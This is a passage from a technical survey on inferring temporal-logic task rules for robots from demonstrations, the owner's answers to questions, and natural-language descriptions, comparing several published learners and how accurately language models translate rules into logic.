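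They take this idea from work on automata by Avellaneda and Petrenko in 2018.

The result depends heavily on n. With n = 2, any of the four small formulas above qualifies, because none of them implies another. With n = 9, which is the size of the owner's rule, the answer is too strict. The formula

e U (a ∧ XG b)

has size seven and fits both demonstrations. It means that the robot pauses for as long as it likes, picks up, and from then on only delivers. It implies the owner's rule, G¬r ∧ F(a ∧ F b), but also rejects a·e·b, where the robot pauses on the way. The learner therefore can't return the owner's rule until the owner has demonstrated something like a·e·b. On the other hand, the strict formula keeps the robot out of the restricted room, although nobody has shown a run that enters it.

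Bounding the formula's size also makes convergence possible. Gold showed in 1967 that no learner can identify every LTLf rule from acceptable runs alone. To learn the rule "true", which accepts every run, a learner must settle on it after finitely many demonstrations. But some other formula accepts exactly the runs shown so far, and the learner would be wrong if that were the owner's rule. If the set of letters is fixed and the bound is at least the size of the owner's rule, the learner has only finitely many formulas to consider. Each formula that wrongly rejects an acceptable run is eliminated once the owner shows that run, and the strictest remaining formula is then the owner's rule. However, the owner has to show all those runs, and the learner doesn't know how large the rule is.

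One of the two algorithms that Roy and colleagues give for LTLf creates its own negative examples:

1. It starts with "true" as its best formula so far.
2. A solver finds another formula within the size bound that accepts every demonstration and rejects every negative example created so far.
3. If the new formula is strictly stricter than the best one, it becomes the best. The program adds a run that the old formula accepts and the new one rejects.
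4. If the new formula is equivalent to the best one, the program discards it. Otherwise it adds a run that the new formula accepts and the best one rejects.
5. When the solver finds no more formulas, the best one is the answer.

Suppose the first new formula is F b. The program then adds the run e, in which the robot never delivers, as a negative example. This also rules out ¬b, which accepts e. The added runs never exclude a better answer, because any formula stricter than the current best must reject them too. But the program has to solve the usual NP-hard passive learning problem in each round, and it also has to check whether one formula implies another.

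The second algorithm makes the solver do more of the comparison and was about 2.7 times as fast on common patterns. Its guarantee holds for n = 10 only if it considers runs of up to 2^2048 (about 10^616) steps. Roy and colleagues stopped at eight steps and gave up the guarantee.

They tested both algorithms on 12 formulas based on Dwyer's patterns, with 10,000 positive ten-step runs for each formula. The faster algorithm found a formula at least as strict as the original in five cases, and the other did so in three. In the remaining cases, the learned formula accepted runs that the original forbids. Two of the original formulas exceeded the size limit of ten, and the time limit of 1,000 seconds probably explains some of the other failures.

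A strict formula may also describe the demonstrations without being a rule anyone was following. The program learned from logs of a simulated unmanned aircraft that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll, but that may be how the aircraft turns regardless of what its operator wants.

### How good runs can support a prohibition

If the owner picks demonstrations at random from the runs the rule allows, each correct demonstration can also add evidence for a stricter rule. Of the 64 possible three-step runs, F(a ∧ F b) allows ten, and the full rule, which adds G¬r, allows seven. A particular good delivery therefore has probability 1/10 under the shorter rule and 1/7 under the full one. Ten good deliveries favour the full rule by a factor of (10/7)¹⁰, or about 35.

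The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum described the size principle in 2000. If examples are drawn from what the rule allows, a rule that allows fewer things gives each example a higher probability. Each careful delivery is therefore evidence for the prohibition, whereas an exact learner would still leave it out after a million of them.

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, build a learner on this principle. Its formulas are conjunctions of three templates, which come from Dwyer's patterns:

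- a condition always holds,
- a subtask eventually gets done, if it is needed,
- one subtask doesn't happen before another.

Counting the runs that each formula allows would be difficult, so they count conjuncts instead. A formula with N conjuncts has 2ᴺ possible combinations of true and false, and only one of them makes the whole formula true. If all combinations are equally likely by chance, then for a run that satisfies both φ₁ and φ₂,

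P(run | φ₁) / P(run | φ₂) = 2^(N₁ − N₂).

An extra conjunct doubles a formula's likelihood for each demonstration that satisfies it, so ten such demonstrations multiply the likelihood by 1,024. A run that violates the formula gets a very small probability instead of zero, so an occasional exception doesn't rule the formula out.

The number of conjuncts is a crude substitute for the number of runs allowed. The learner includes a conjunct for every pair in a sequence, so a chain of five subtasks has ten ordering conjuncts, even though the four between neighbours imply the other six. Each demonstration therefore favours the chain over no ordering by a factor of 1,024, whereas counting only those four would give a factor of 16.

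The priors also favour strict rules, since each candidate prohibition or subtask has an 80% prior probability of being in the rule. For the order of the subtasks, Shah and colleagues compared three priors: a single chain of all the subtasks, several separate chains, and a set of trees in which one subtask can come before several others.

They first tested these priors in a simulated world with places to visit and threats to avoid. When the rule was to visit four places in a fixed order, the tree prior came closer to the true rule with few demonstrations. With more, the separate-chains prior recovered the rule exactly, while the tree prior still hadn't after 30. They also tried a likelihood that assigns the same value to a demonstration under every formula that allows it. As the size principle predicts, this favoured simple formulas that captured little of the task.

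The main test was setting a dinner table. Six people gave 71 demonstrations with up to eight pieces, such as plates, cutlery and a mug. The correct rule was to keep both wrists away from a centrepiece, place every piece the meal required, and put down the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. In the learner's templates, this rule has 12 conjuncts and 63 nodes, which is far too large for an exact learner.

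With the separate-chains prior, the correct rule was always among the five most probable formulas. With the tree prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula also required the fork to be placed before the spoon, an ordering that people had broken in only four demonstrations. Shah and colleagues consider such extra orderings harmless because they don't lead to incorrect behavior, but a robot following that formula would leave the spoon off the table if it couldn't find the fork.

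### Detours as evidence

A person's route can reveal a rule if they normally avoid unnecessary effort. If the way through the restricted room is 10 metres long and the owner walks 15 metres around it, the learner can infer that something forbids the shorter route.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) make this precise in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* by assuming that a demonstration's cost is at most 1 + δ times that of the lowest-cost run the rule allows. Any run whose cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ must then break the rule. If δ = 0.2, the owner's detour implies that every route under 12.5 metres is forbidden, including the one through the room. If δ = 0.7, the limit is 8.8 metres, so the learner can't conclude anything about that room.

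Their program proposes a small formula and searches for a lower-cost run that satisfies it. If it finds one, it adds that run as a negative example and proposes another formula. It increases the size only when no formula of the current size works. With negative examples, it makes sense again to look for the smallest formula. If the planner always finds a lower-cost run when one exists, and certain other assumptions hold, the program returns a shortest formula under which the demonstrations are close enough to optimal.

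The method can't learn a rule if following it takes no extra effort. In one test, a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. On the first map, the coffee machine was on the way to the goal, so the program didn't learn that the coffee had to come before the goal. On a second map, the demonstrator had to double back for the coffee, and the program learned the full order from the two demonstrations together. Similarly, if the restricted room is out of the way, the owner's routes don't show that it is forbidden. The robot would then be free to enter the room in a new building where it offers a shortcut.

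Chou and colleagues also taught a robot arm to press a tap's button, pick up a cup and take it to a customer without spilling. A person recorded two demonstrations in virtual reality, and δ was 0.7. The program found the correct formula on its third attempt, and each attempt took 30 minutes. Both demonstrations passed through another area where the robot could have handed over the cup. The learned rule didn't require going there, since the demonstrator hadn't made a detour to do so.

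*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) uses a similar idea without templates. A genetic algorithm evolves formulas that all the demonstrations satisfy and that an agent's earlier runs violate as often as possible, penalizing larger formulas. The agent then learns to maximize its reward under the new formula, and its new runs serve as further negative examples.

They also trained agents on the learned formulas and checked the resulting runs against the true rule, which the studies of wrongly inferred rules in an earlier section didn't do. When the true rule was to always avoid red areas and to avoid blue ones until reaching green, 1.3% of the runs that satisfied the learned formula broke it. For "visit red, green and blue in that order", the figure was 18.5%, so the small differences between the formulas mattered.

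When the agents had to insert a peg into holes at new angles, they broke the true rule in 63.3% of runs. Most of these violations were small, and Cho and colleagues attribute some of them to the agents' training rather than to the formula.

### Comparing the person with random behaviour

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, don't assume that people take efficient routes. They assume only that a person follows the rule at least as often as someone acting at random would. Let p be the share of demonstrations that satisfy a rule, and q the probability that random actions satisfy it. The rule's score per demonstration is

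p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

provided that p is at least q. If every demonstration satisfies the rule, this is just ln(1/q), so rules that random behaviour rarely satisfies score highest. Suppose random actions produce each of the 64 three-step runs equally often:

| Rule | Runs allowed | Score if all demonstrations satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| true | 64 | 0 |
| X(a U b) | 20 | 1.16 |
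| F(a ∧ F b) | 10 | 1.86 |
| G¬r ∧ F(a ∧ F b) (the owner's rule) | 7 | 2.21 |
| e U (a ∧ XG b) | 2 | 3.47 |

The owner's rule beats the looser ones, but the overly strict rule in the last row beats the owner's. The strict rule would still win, with a score of 2.28, if the owner broke it in one demonstration out of five. A habit that the owner usually follows can therefore outrank the real rule.

Correct demonstrations give little evidence for a rule that is easy to follow by accident. If random actions avoid a remote room 99% of the time, 100 demonstrations that all avoid it favour a ban on that room over no ban by a factor of only 2.7.

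Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method on a robot that already had the rule "recharge, and never touch lava". Five demonstrations were meant to teach it not to recharge while wet. The 930 candidate rules included some strange ones, such as that the robot should be wet before entering lava. The program returned exactly the intended rule in about 95 seconds.

The program saved time by recording in advance which candidates imply which others. When two rules fit the same demonstrations and one implies the other, the stricter one never scores lower, so the program needed to calculate q only 172 times. Calculating q exactly is #P-complete in general, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a SAT problem. Counting them is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists. Here the calculation took 0.4 seconds on average because the world was small.

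*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) extends this approach to larger sets of rules. A planner finds a run whose label, if changed, would make the demonstrations less surprising. An ordinary learner then looks for a simple automaton that fits the conjectured labels. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) describes the goal as minimising the length of the task's description plus that of the demonstrations given the task. A very strict rule is therefore preferred only if it shortens the description of the demonstrations by more than its own extra length.

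### When a habit looks like a rule

The methods make different assumptions about the person, so they also mistake different habits for rules:

| Method | What it assumes about the person | Which habits it can mistake for rules |
|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | They show every relevant kind of acceptable run. | Habits they never break, if a formula within the size limit can express them |
| Shah and colleagues | Their rule is a conjunction of the templates. | Habits that match a template and that they rarely break |
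| Chou and colleagues | They come close to minimising a cost whose general form is known, though its details may not be. | Habits that cost more extra effort than δ allows |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | They follow the rule at least as often as chance would. | Habits they usually keep and random actions rarely would |

If the owner always takes the longer route because the view is better, Chou's method will treat the shorter one as forbidden. If the owner always pauses before picking up, and the pause doesn't increase the quantity being minimized, Chou's method will not learn the pause as a rule, while the other three methods may.

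*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) presents a program that stores habits separately from rules. The program treats situations that many demonstrations have in common as subgoals, and builds an automaton that records which subgoals the robot has completed. The automaton gives each step a probability based on how often people chose it. If most people put down the fork first and a few put down the spoon first, the robot is more likely to start with the fork but may start with the spoon. But if everyone puts down the fork first, the automaton never allows the spoon first, so it still treats a habit without exceptions as a rule.

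Bad examples don't always solve this problem. Shah and colleagues also used 24 simulated air-combat exercises, which an expert had marked as successes or failures. One objective was to lose no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft. The learned formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, because they usually did so in the exercises that met the objective.

Errors in the record have the opposite effect. If a faulty sensor records a correct delivery as a·r·b, a learner that requires its formula to fit every demonstration can no longer return G¬r. Methods that tolerate occasional violations can still return it, but for the same reason they can mistake a habit with occasional exceptions for a rule.

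### What a restricted class does to the search

If the rule must be a conjunction of templates, the strictest rule that fits the demonstrations is easy to find. As in the earlier method for lists of requirements, the learner deletes every requirement that some demonstration violates, but now it keeps all the rest. It skips the NP-hard step of finding the fewest requirements that rule out the bad runs, and a long rule takes no more work than a short one.

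Two demonstrations can be enough to infer the delivery rule. One such pair is a·b and a·b·a·e, used with that method's four templates: "x at some point", "never x", "x and later y" and "y follows every x". The first demonstration rules out requirements such as "a pickup follows every delivery". The second rules out "a delivery follows every pickup" and "never pause". Together, the remaining requirements are equivalent to G¬r ∧ F(a ∧ F b).

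The owner's rule allows a·b·a·e, in which the robot delivers one parcel, picks up another and then stops. But someone showing how to make a delivery would hardly think to demonstrate it. If the owner shows only runs that end with a delivery, the learner will keep the requirement that a delivery follows every pickup.

No demonstrations will help if the class can't express the rule. Suppose the owner objects to a second pickup before a delivery. None of these four templates uses X, and neither do the three that Shah and colleagues use. Without X, a formula can't distinguish a run from the same run with a step repeated, so any conjunction of these templates that accepts a·b also accepts a·a·b, the double pickup. The learner will find a formula that fits every demonstration, and its output won't show that the owner's rule was never among the candidates.

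## Can asking the person replace more examples and more search?

Asking can replace most of the examples but not the search. A program that chooses its own questions can identify a seven-node rule from about 21 yes-or-no answers, and some of its questions will be about runs the owner would never have thought to demonstrate. To choose its questions, the program has to keep track of every formula that still fits the answers, which takes more computing than finding one. Most of the evidence comes from simulated owners who never make mistakes. Describing the rule in English would be easier for the owner, but language models often turn such descriptions into the wrong formula.

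### Keeping every formula that fits

An exact learner returns one smallest formula, even if others also fit the labels. A learner can instead keep the version space, which is the set of all formulas up to some size that are consistent with the labels so far. If two of these formulas differ in meaning, one accepts some run that the other rejects. The learner can ask the owner about that run, and either answer rules out one of the two.

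The formula X(a U b) fits the delivery robot's four labelled runs. So does X(a U b) ∧ G¬r, which adds the ban on the restricted room. The shortest run on which the two formulas disagree is r·b, where the robot enters the restricted room and then delivers. The owner rejects r·b, which rules out X(a U b).

Suppose the program next compares X(a U b) ∧ G¬r with the owner's actual rule, G¬r ∧ F(a ∧ F b). One of the shortest runs that separate them is e·b, where the robot pauses and then delivers without a parcel. The owner rejects this run too. After six labels, the owner's rule is the program's best guess, but the program must keep asking until all remaining formulas accept the same runs.

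Asking the owner fixes the worst problem with choosing the smallest formula, which is that it leaves out prohibitions. As long as some formula φ and the stricter φ ∧ G¬r are both still candidates, the program can't finish without asking about a run that satisfies φ but enters the restricted room. The program comes up with this run, so the owner doesn't have to, and the owner can judge it from a description or a simulation without the robot carrying it out.

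### Roy and Huang's learner

Roy and Huang built a learner of this kind for LTLf. It works as follows:

1. The owner labels a few initial runs.
2. The program lists formulas in order of size, up to a limit, and keeps those that fit the labels. A smallest one becomes the hypothesis.
3. The program picks another remaining formula, the rival, and looks for a run on which it disagrees with the hypothesis.
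4. If there is no such run, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the program drops the rival without asking anything.
5. Otherwise the owner labels the run. If the label contradicts the hypothesis, the rival takes its place. The program also deletes every other formula that the label contradicts.
6. The program stops when no remaining formula disagrees with the hypothesis.

The main example is the rule against a second pickup before a delivery, G(a → X(¬a U b)), where a is a pickup and b is a delivery. The program started with two labeled runs, an acceptable one with a pickup followed by a delivery and an unacceptable one with both in the same step. In response to a question about whether anything required was missing, it was told that the object should be delivered after a pickup. It used this as a hint, G(a → F b), and searched compatible formulas first. At one point its hypothesis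 required only that some delivery come after each pickup. The run a·a·b satisfies that hypothesis but breaks the true rule, and it was labeled unacceptable. The program needed 16 labels in total, including the first two, and 20 without the hint.

Roy and Huang prove that the program ends with a formula equivalent to the target if the target is among the formulas searched and the program can find a separating run for any two formulas that differ in meaning. If the formulas searched have N different meanings, the program asks at most N − 1 questions after the initial labels, because each question rules out at least one meaning. The program stops only when one meaning is left, and that meaning must be the target's because correct labels never rule out the target.

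The number of questions can be that large. Suppose there are 1,000 shelves and the owner's rule is that the run must start at a particular one. Each run starts at one shelf, so each "no" eliminates only one candidate rule, and the program may need 999 questions. In the best case, every answer halves the number of candidates, and 23 answers are enough to identify the rule among five million.

The condition that the target is among the formulas searched is easy to violate and hard to check. Each question separates two formulas that fit all the earlier labels, so one of them always fits the new label. Questions therefore cannot empty the version space, even if the target was never in it. An owner whose rule is too large for the search could answer every question correctly and still receive a wrong formula, with no sign of the error.

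Checking the final formula on fresh random runs offers some protection against error. If the formula matches the person's labels on all of 60 such runs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on runs from the same source is at most 5%. This check needs far fewer labels than the hundreds required to guarantee that every consistent formula is accurate, because it tests a single formula chosen before the runs are drawn.

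### What the experiments found

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 targets in 5,540 runs. For 20 targets, the questions could use any sequence of events over three propositions. The other 16 targets were set in four small simulated worlds, such as an office and a taxi game, and the questions could use only sequences possible in those worlds. The learner usually began with ten random labelled traces. When it compared the hypothesis with every rival, it found a formula equivalent to the target every time.

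With no restriction on the traces, the cost depended on the size of the target:

| Target size | Labels needed, including the first ten | Range | Formulas generated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 | 10–13 | 200 | 0.01 s |
| 3 | 11.4 | 10–13 | 1,000 | 0.01 s |
| 5 | 15.7 | 10–20 | 56,000 | 0.1 s |
| 6 | 18.6 | 14–22 | 536,000 | 1.1 s |
| 7 | 20.9 | 13–32 | 3.9 million | 7.9 s |

All figures except the ranges are averages. Between sizes three and seven, the number of formulas grows almost 4,000-fold, while the number of labels less than doubles. After the first ten labels, the program asked an average of 6.2 questions over all 20 targets and 2.5 in the simulated worlds.

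Roy and Huang don't report how often the first hypothesis, a smallest formula consistent with the initial traces, was already right. The ranges they report show that some runs with targets of two, three and five nodes ended after the first ten labels, so every formula still in the version space meant the same as the first hypothesis. No run with a target of six or seven nodes ended that early. But a run with further questions may also have started with the right formula, since some questions only rule out other formulas.

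The guarantee requires the program to compare every rival. A quicker version stopped if the top three rivals on its list produced no question. Depending on how it ordered the list, this version found between 64 and 100 of 100 unrestricted targets, and between 40 and 64 of 80 in the simulated worlds. It often stopped because the top three were rewordings of the hypothesis.

Random tests caught the resulting mistakes only some of the time. With unrestricted traces, 60 random tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the simulated worlds, 60 tests exposed 3 of the 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21. The formulas that the tests missed were wrong on at most about 0.2% of random runs. Such rare errors can still matter because a robot may seek out a shortcut that its formula wrongly allows.

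Asking few questions in the simulated worlds also has a drawback. In the taxi game, nobody can be dropped off without first being picked up, so "eventually deliver" and "pick up, then deliver" agree on every possible run, and the program has no reason to ask which one the owner means. Likewise, if the door to the restricted room were locked in the simulation, the program could leave out G¬r without asking.

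### The search remains

For targets of size seven, listing the formulas took 8.8 seconds on average, compared with 22.4 seconds for a version of the program that used a SAT solver. When Roy and Huang raised the size limit from eight to nine, the program generated 31 million formulas in a test run, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory. The SAT version used 0.6 GB but finished only two of eight runs within ten minutes. It had already found a correct formula in all eight, and spent the remaining time ruling out other encodings of formulas it had already checked.

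By their measure, the delivery rule has size eight, one more than the largest target in their experiments. They always set the size limit one above the target's size, as if the owner had told the program roughly how long the rule was. With the same help, learning the delivery rule would probably take about a minute. The formula for a chore with nine subgoals has 26 nodes, and no computer could list all the formulas of that size.

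Asking questions therefore saves the owner time but takes more computation, because the learner has to consider every formula that fits, whereas a passive learner can stop at the first one.

### What earlier learners asked of people

A learner that Camacho and McIlraith published in 2019 asks a harder question. According to Roy and Huang, it finds the smallest consistent formula and asks whether that formula is correct. If it isn't, the teacher has to supply a run that the formula misclassifies, and the learner searches again. An owner acting as the teacher must therefore read a formula, notice what is missing and construct a counterexample. People often misread even short formulas and tend to approve wrong ones, so the owner could easily approve a formula that lacks a prohibition.

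Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, ask the user for one example run and a description of the task. Their program computes a small set of candidate formulas, asks the user about behaviours that distinguish them, and doesn't expand the set later. This avoids listing millions of formulas, but as Roy and Huang point out, the target formula may not be in the set. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language* (2022) adds that the description has to be in structured English, which an untrained owner might find restrictive.

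### Acting before the rule is certain

In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) give each candidate formula a probability. The formulas are conjunctions of the three templates from the dinner-table experiment in the previous section. The robot sees a few demonstrations, then performs a run and asks the person whether it was acceptable. It chooses the run whose probability of being acceptable is closest to one half.

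In their example, the robot assigns 70% probability to the rule that it must place the bowl and never the fork, and 30% to a stricter rule that also requires the plate to come before the bowl. The robot would learn nothing from placing the fork, which both rules forbid, or from placing the plate and then the bowl, which both allow. Placing only the bowl would distinguish the rules, because only the first allows it.

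If nobody is available to answer, the robot can still act by planning a run that is likely to be acceptable given all the probabilities. Here it would place the plate, then the bowl, and leave the fork alone, which satisfies both rules. Similarly, the delivery robot can always repeat a·b, because every formula in its version space accepts that run. It needs more information only when circumstances rule out the runs it already knows are safe. But a robot that tries to satisfy every plausible rule will follow some unnecessary ones, for example by waiting for a plate that nobody wants.

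Shah and colleagues first tested this in simulation, with up to five places to visit and five threats to avoid. One learner received two demonstrations and then asked up to six questions. Another received the same total number of runs, all of them correct demonstrations. Both learners were about equally confident at the end, but the one that asked questions was closer to the true rule. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated demonstrations had made the other learner increasingly sure of a rule that was too strict.

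They also tested the method with 27 participants, who each taught a robot arm to set a table with up to five objects, using two demonstrations and answers to three questions. The robot then performed the task three times for each participant and never set the table incorrectly. Yet the formula it rated most probable was the true rule for only 16 of the 27 participants, and differed from it by one requirement for another six. A robot can evidently behave correctly without identifying the rule, at least on a small task in familiar conditions. Three performances per participant are too few to reveal rare mistakes, and the researchers told the participants what to teach, so the study didn't test whether people can judge a robot's performance against their own wishes.

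### How reliable are people's labels?

In Roy and Huang's experiments, a program with access to the target formula gave all the answers. A real owner will sometimes answer wrongly. One wrong answer permanently removes the target from the version space, and the learning program will still return some other formula.

Suppose an owner gets 5% of labels wrong, independently of each other. A seven-node target takes 21 labels on average, and the chance of getting all 21 right is about 34%. With a 1% error rate, it is 81%. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the 34% to about 86%, but it would take 63 answers and help only with random slips. If the owner consistently misjudges a certain kind of run, they will give the same wrong answer each time.

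The questions may also be harder to answer than average, because questions chosen to separate similar formulas will tend to be about borderline cases. Some of the runs may also be odd. In one of the first runs in the pickup example, the robot picks up and delivers in the same instant, and an owner may have no settled opinion about such a run.

There is little direct evidence on how often people mislabel runs. Greenman and colleagues studied whether people can tell if a trace satisfies a formula, but the researchers supplied the formula, so a wrong answer may only mean that someone misread it. If people approve runs as readily as the participants of Siu and colleagues approved specifications, the learner could lose the correct formula. This happens when an owner accepts r·b without noticing the restricted room, because that label deletes every formula that contains the prohibition. Shah and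 colleagues assumed that their participants' labels were correct, but a wrong label does less damage in their method, because a formula that contradicts it becomes much less probable but can recover if later labels support it. Roy and Huang leave a study with human users and noisy labels to future work.

### Saying the rule in English

A person who can describe the rule may not need to label any examples. A language model can turn a sentence into a formula without searching through the alternatives, so the NP-hardness of fitting examples doesn't apply. But the formula often has a different meaning from the sentence.

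Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six language models translate 15 requirements from real software documents. On a single attempt, accuracy ranged from 63% (GPT-5 mini) to 83% (GPT-5.2). *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* tested models on 5,900 sentences based on randomly generated formulas. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68% correctly and GPT-5.5 63%. When the sentences were worded as instructions to a robot moving between coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 48% of the time.

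Accuracy fell as the formulas grew, even after the researchers accounted for sentence length. Rules for long tasks are therefore hard to find by search and also hard to translate from sentences. However, random formulas can be stranger than anything a person would ask for, and some of the errors came from faulty sentences. The researchers checked the sentences that every model got wrong and rewrote the faulty ones, which raised the average score by about nine percentage points.

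Models rarely write malformed formulas. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 94% of its system's formulas were well formed but only 28% had the intended meaning. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) restricts the model to grammatical output at every step, which improved accuracy by about 5% on average. A grammatical formula can still express the wrong rule.

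One of the requirements that Newcomb and Ochoa used was that a manual override is allowed except under two special conditions. The models got it right in only 17% of attempts. A typical wrong answer was

G((m ∧ ¬s₁ ∧ ¬s₂) → X p),

where m means that the automatic mode is on, s₁ and s₂ are the special conditions, and p means that the override is permitted. All the right parts are there, and the formula looks like a faithful translation. But it only describes what happens when neither condition holds. If one of them does hold, the left side of the arrow is false and the whole implication is true, so the formula allows the override in exactly the cases where the requirement forbids it.

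Another requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk, while everyone else may only listen. The models often translated only one half. The missing part was often a prohibition, as with the smallest consistent formula.

Wrong translations are especially dangerous when another program relies on them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a program which checks a plan against a wrong formula can report no violations even when the plan is unsafe. In the robot experiment with coloured regions, software found a controller for 97% of the correctly translated instructions it could handle, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula. A robot using that software would follow a wrong formula just as reliably.

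### Declining to translate

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that determines whether a translation is used or withheld. This step checks whether the formula, translated back into English, still matches the instruction, and whether the model produces formulas with different meanings when it translates the same instruction five times. The program combines the two results into a score and sets the acceptable limit using instructions whose correct translations are known.

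The user chooses a risk budget, such as 10%. If new instructions resemble the ones used for calibration, the expected share of instructions that the program both accepts and mistranslates stays within that budget. In a test with signal temporal logic, GPT-5.2 mistranslated 48% of the instructions. With a 10% budget, the program accepted 35% of all instructions and withheld the rest. Because the budget is a share of all instructions, including those withheld, up to 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong without exceeding it.

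For ordinary LTL, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 50% to 65% of instructions, depending on the difficulty level. With a 10% budget for all levels together, the program accepted nothing. The instructions with the fewest propositions were the hardest, mostly because the model chose the wrong operator or applied it to the wrong part of the sentence.

Consistency was weak evidence of correctness. When the model translated an instruction into signal temporal logic consistently, the translation was still wrong 37.5% of the time. Some instructions may have no single right answer, since Wang and colleagues found 114 in the benchmark with conflicting reference formulas.

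### Combining sentences with questions

A question about a run can settle what an ambiguous sentence means. One instruction in the benchmark has the form "if at some time p, never q". For the delivery robot, this could be "if at some time you pick up a parcel, never enter the restricted room". It has at least two readings:

- F a → G¬r: if the robot picks up at any point, it must stay out of the room for the whole run.
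- G(a → G¬r): once the robot has picked up, it must stay out from then on.

The run r·a, where the robot enters the room and then picks up, violates the first reading and satisfies the second. The owner can choose between the readings by labelling this run, without seeing either formula. A labelled run can also expose a mistranslation. For the override rule, showing the owner a run in which someone uses the override under a special condition would be enough.

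*Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi et al.) reports that adding a natural-language description greatly reduces the number of demonstrations its learner needs. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) presents a robot that turns an instruction into explicit constraints. The user can inspect these constraints before the robot acts, but this helps only if the user notices when one is missing.

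Roy and Huang's hints show what can go wrong when a learner relies on a description. The program can use a hint in two ways. It can restrict the search to formulas that fit the hint, much as ATLAS restricts its search to what the user has specified, or it can only change the order in which it compares rivals. They tested both, with correct and deliberately incorrect hints about the general type of requirement, such as "something happens in the wrong order":

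| Use of the hint | Average labels, unrestricted traces | Targets found, unrestricted traces | Targets found, simulated worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 16.2 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Correct, changes the order | 16.0 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Correct, restricts the search | 14.6 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Incorrect, changes the order | 15.7 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Incorrect, restricts the search | 13.7 | 74 of 100 | 43 of 80 |

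Changing the order is safe but saves almost no labels. Restricting the search saves between one and two labels per target (two in the simulated worlds) when the hint is right, but often loses the target when the hint is wrong. More specific hints, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", saved about two labels when correct and cut the number of targets found from 100 to 58 when incorrect. Language models get a third or more of translations wrong in several of these tests, so saving two labels is a poor reason to let a translated sentence exclude any formulas.

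Descriptions could help more with rules too large to list, because a language model can propose a 26-node formula directly and the person's answers to questions could then test it. Roy and Huang used targets of at most seven nodes and assumed someone had already translated the hints, so their results don't show how well this would work.
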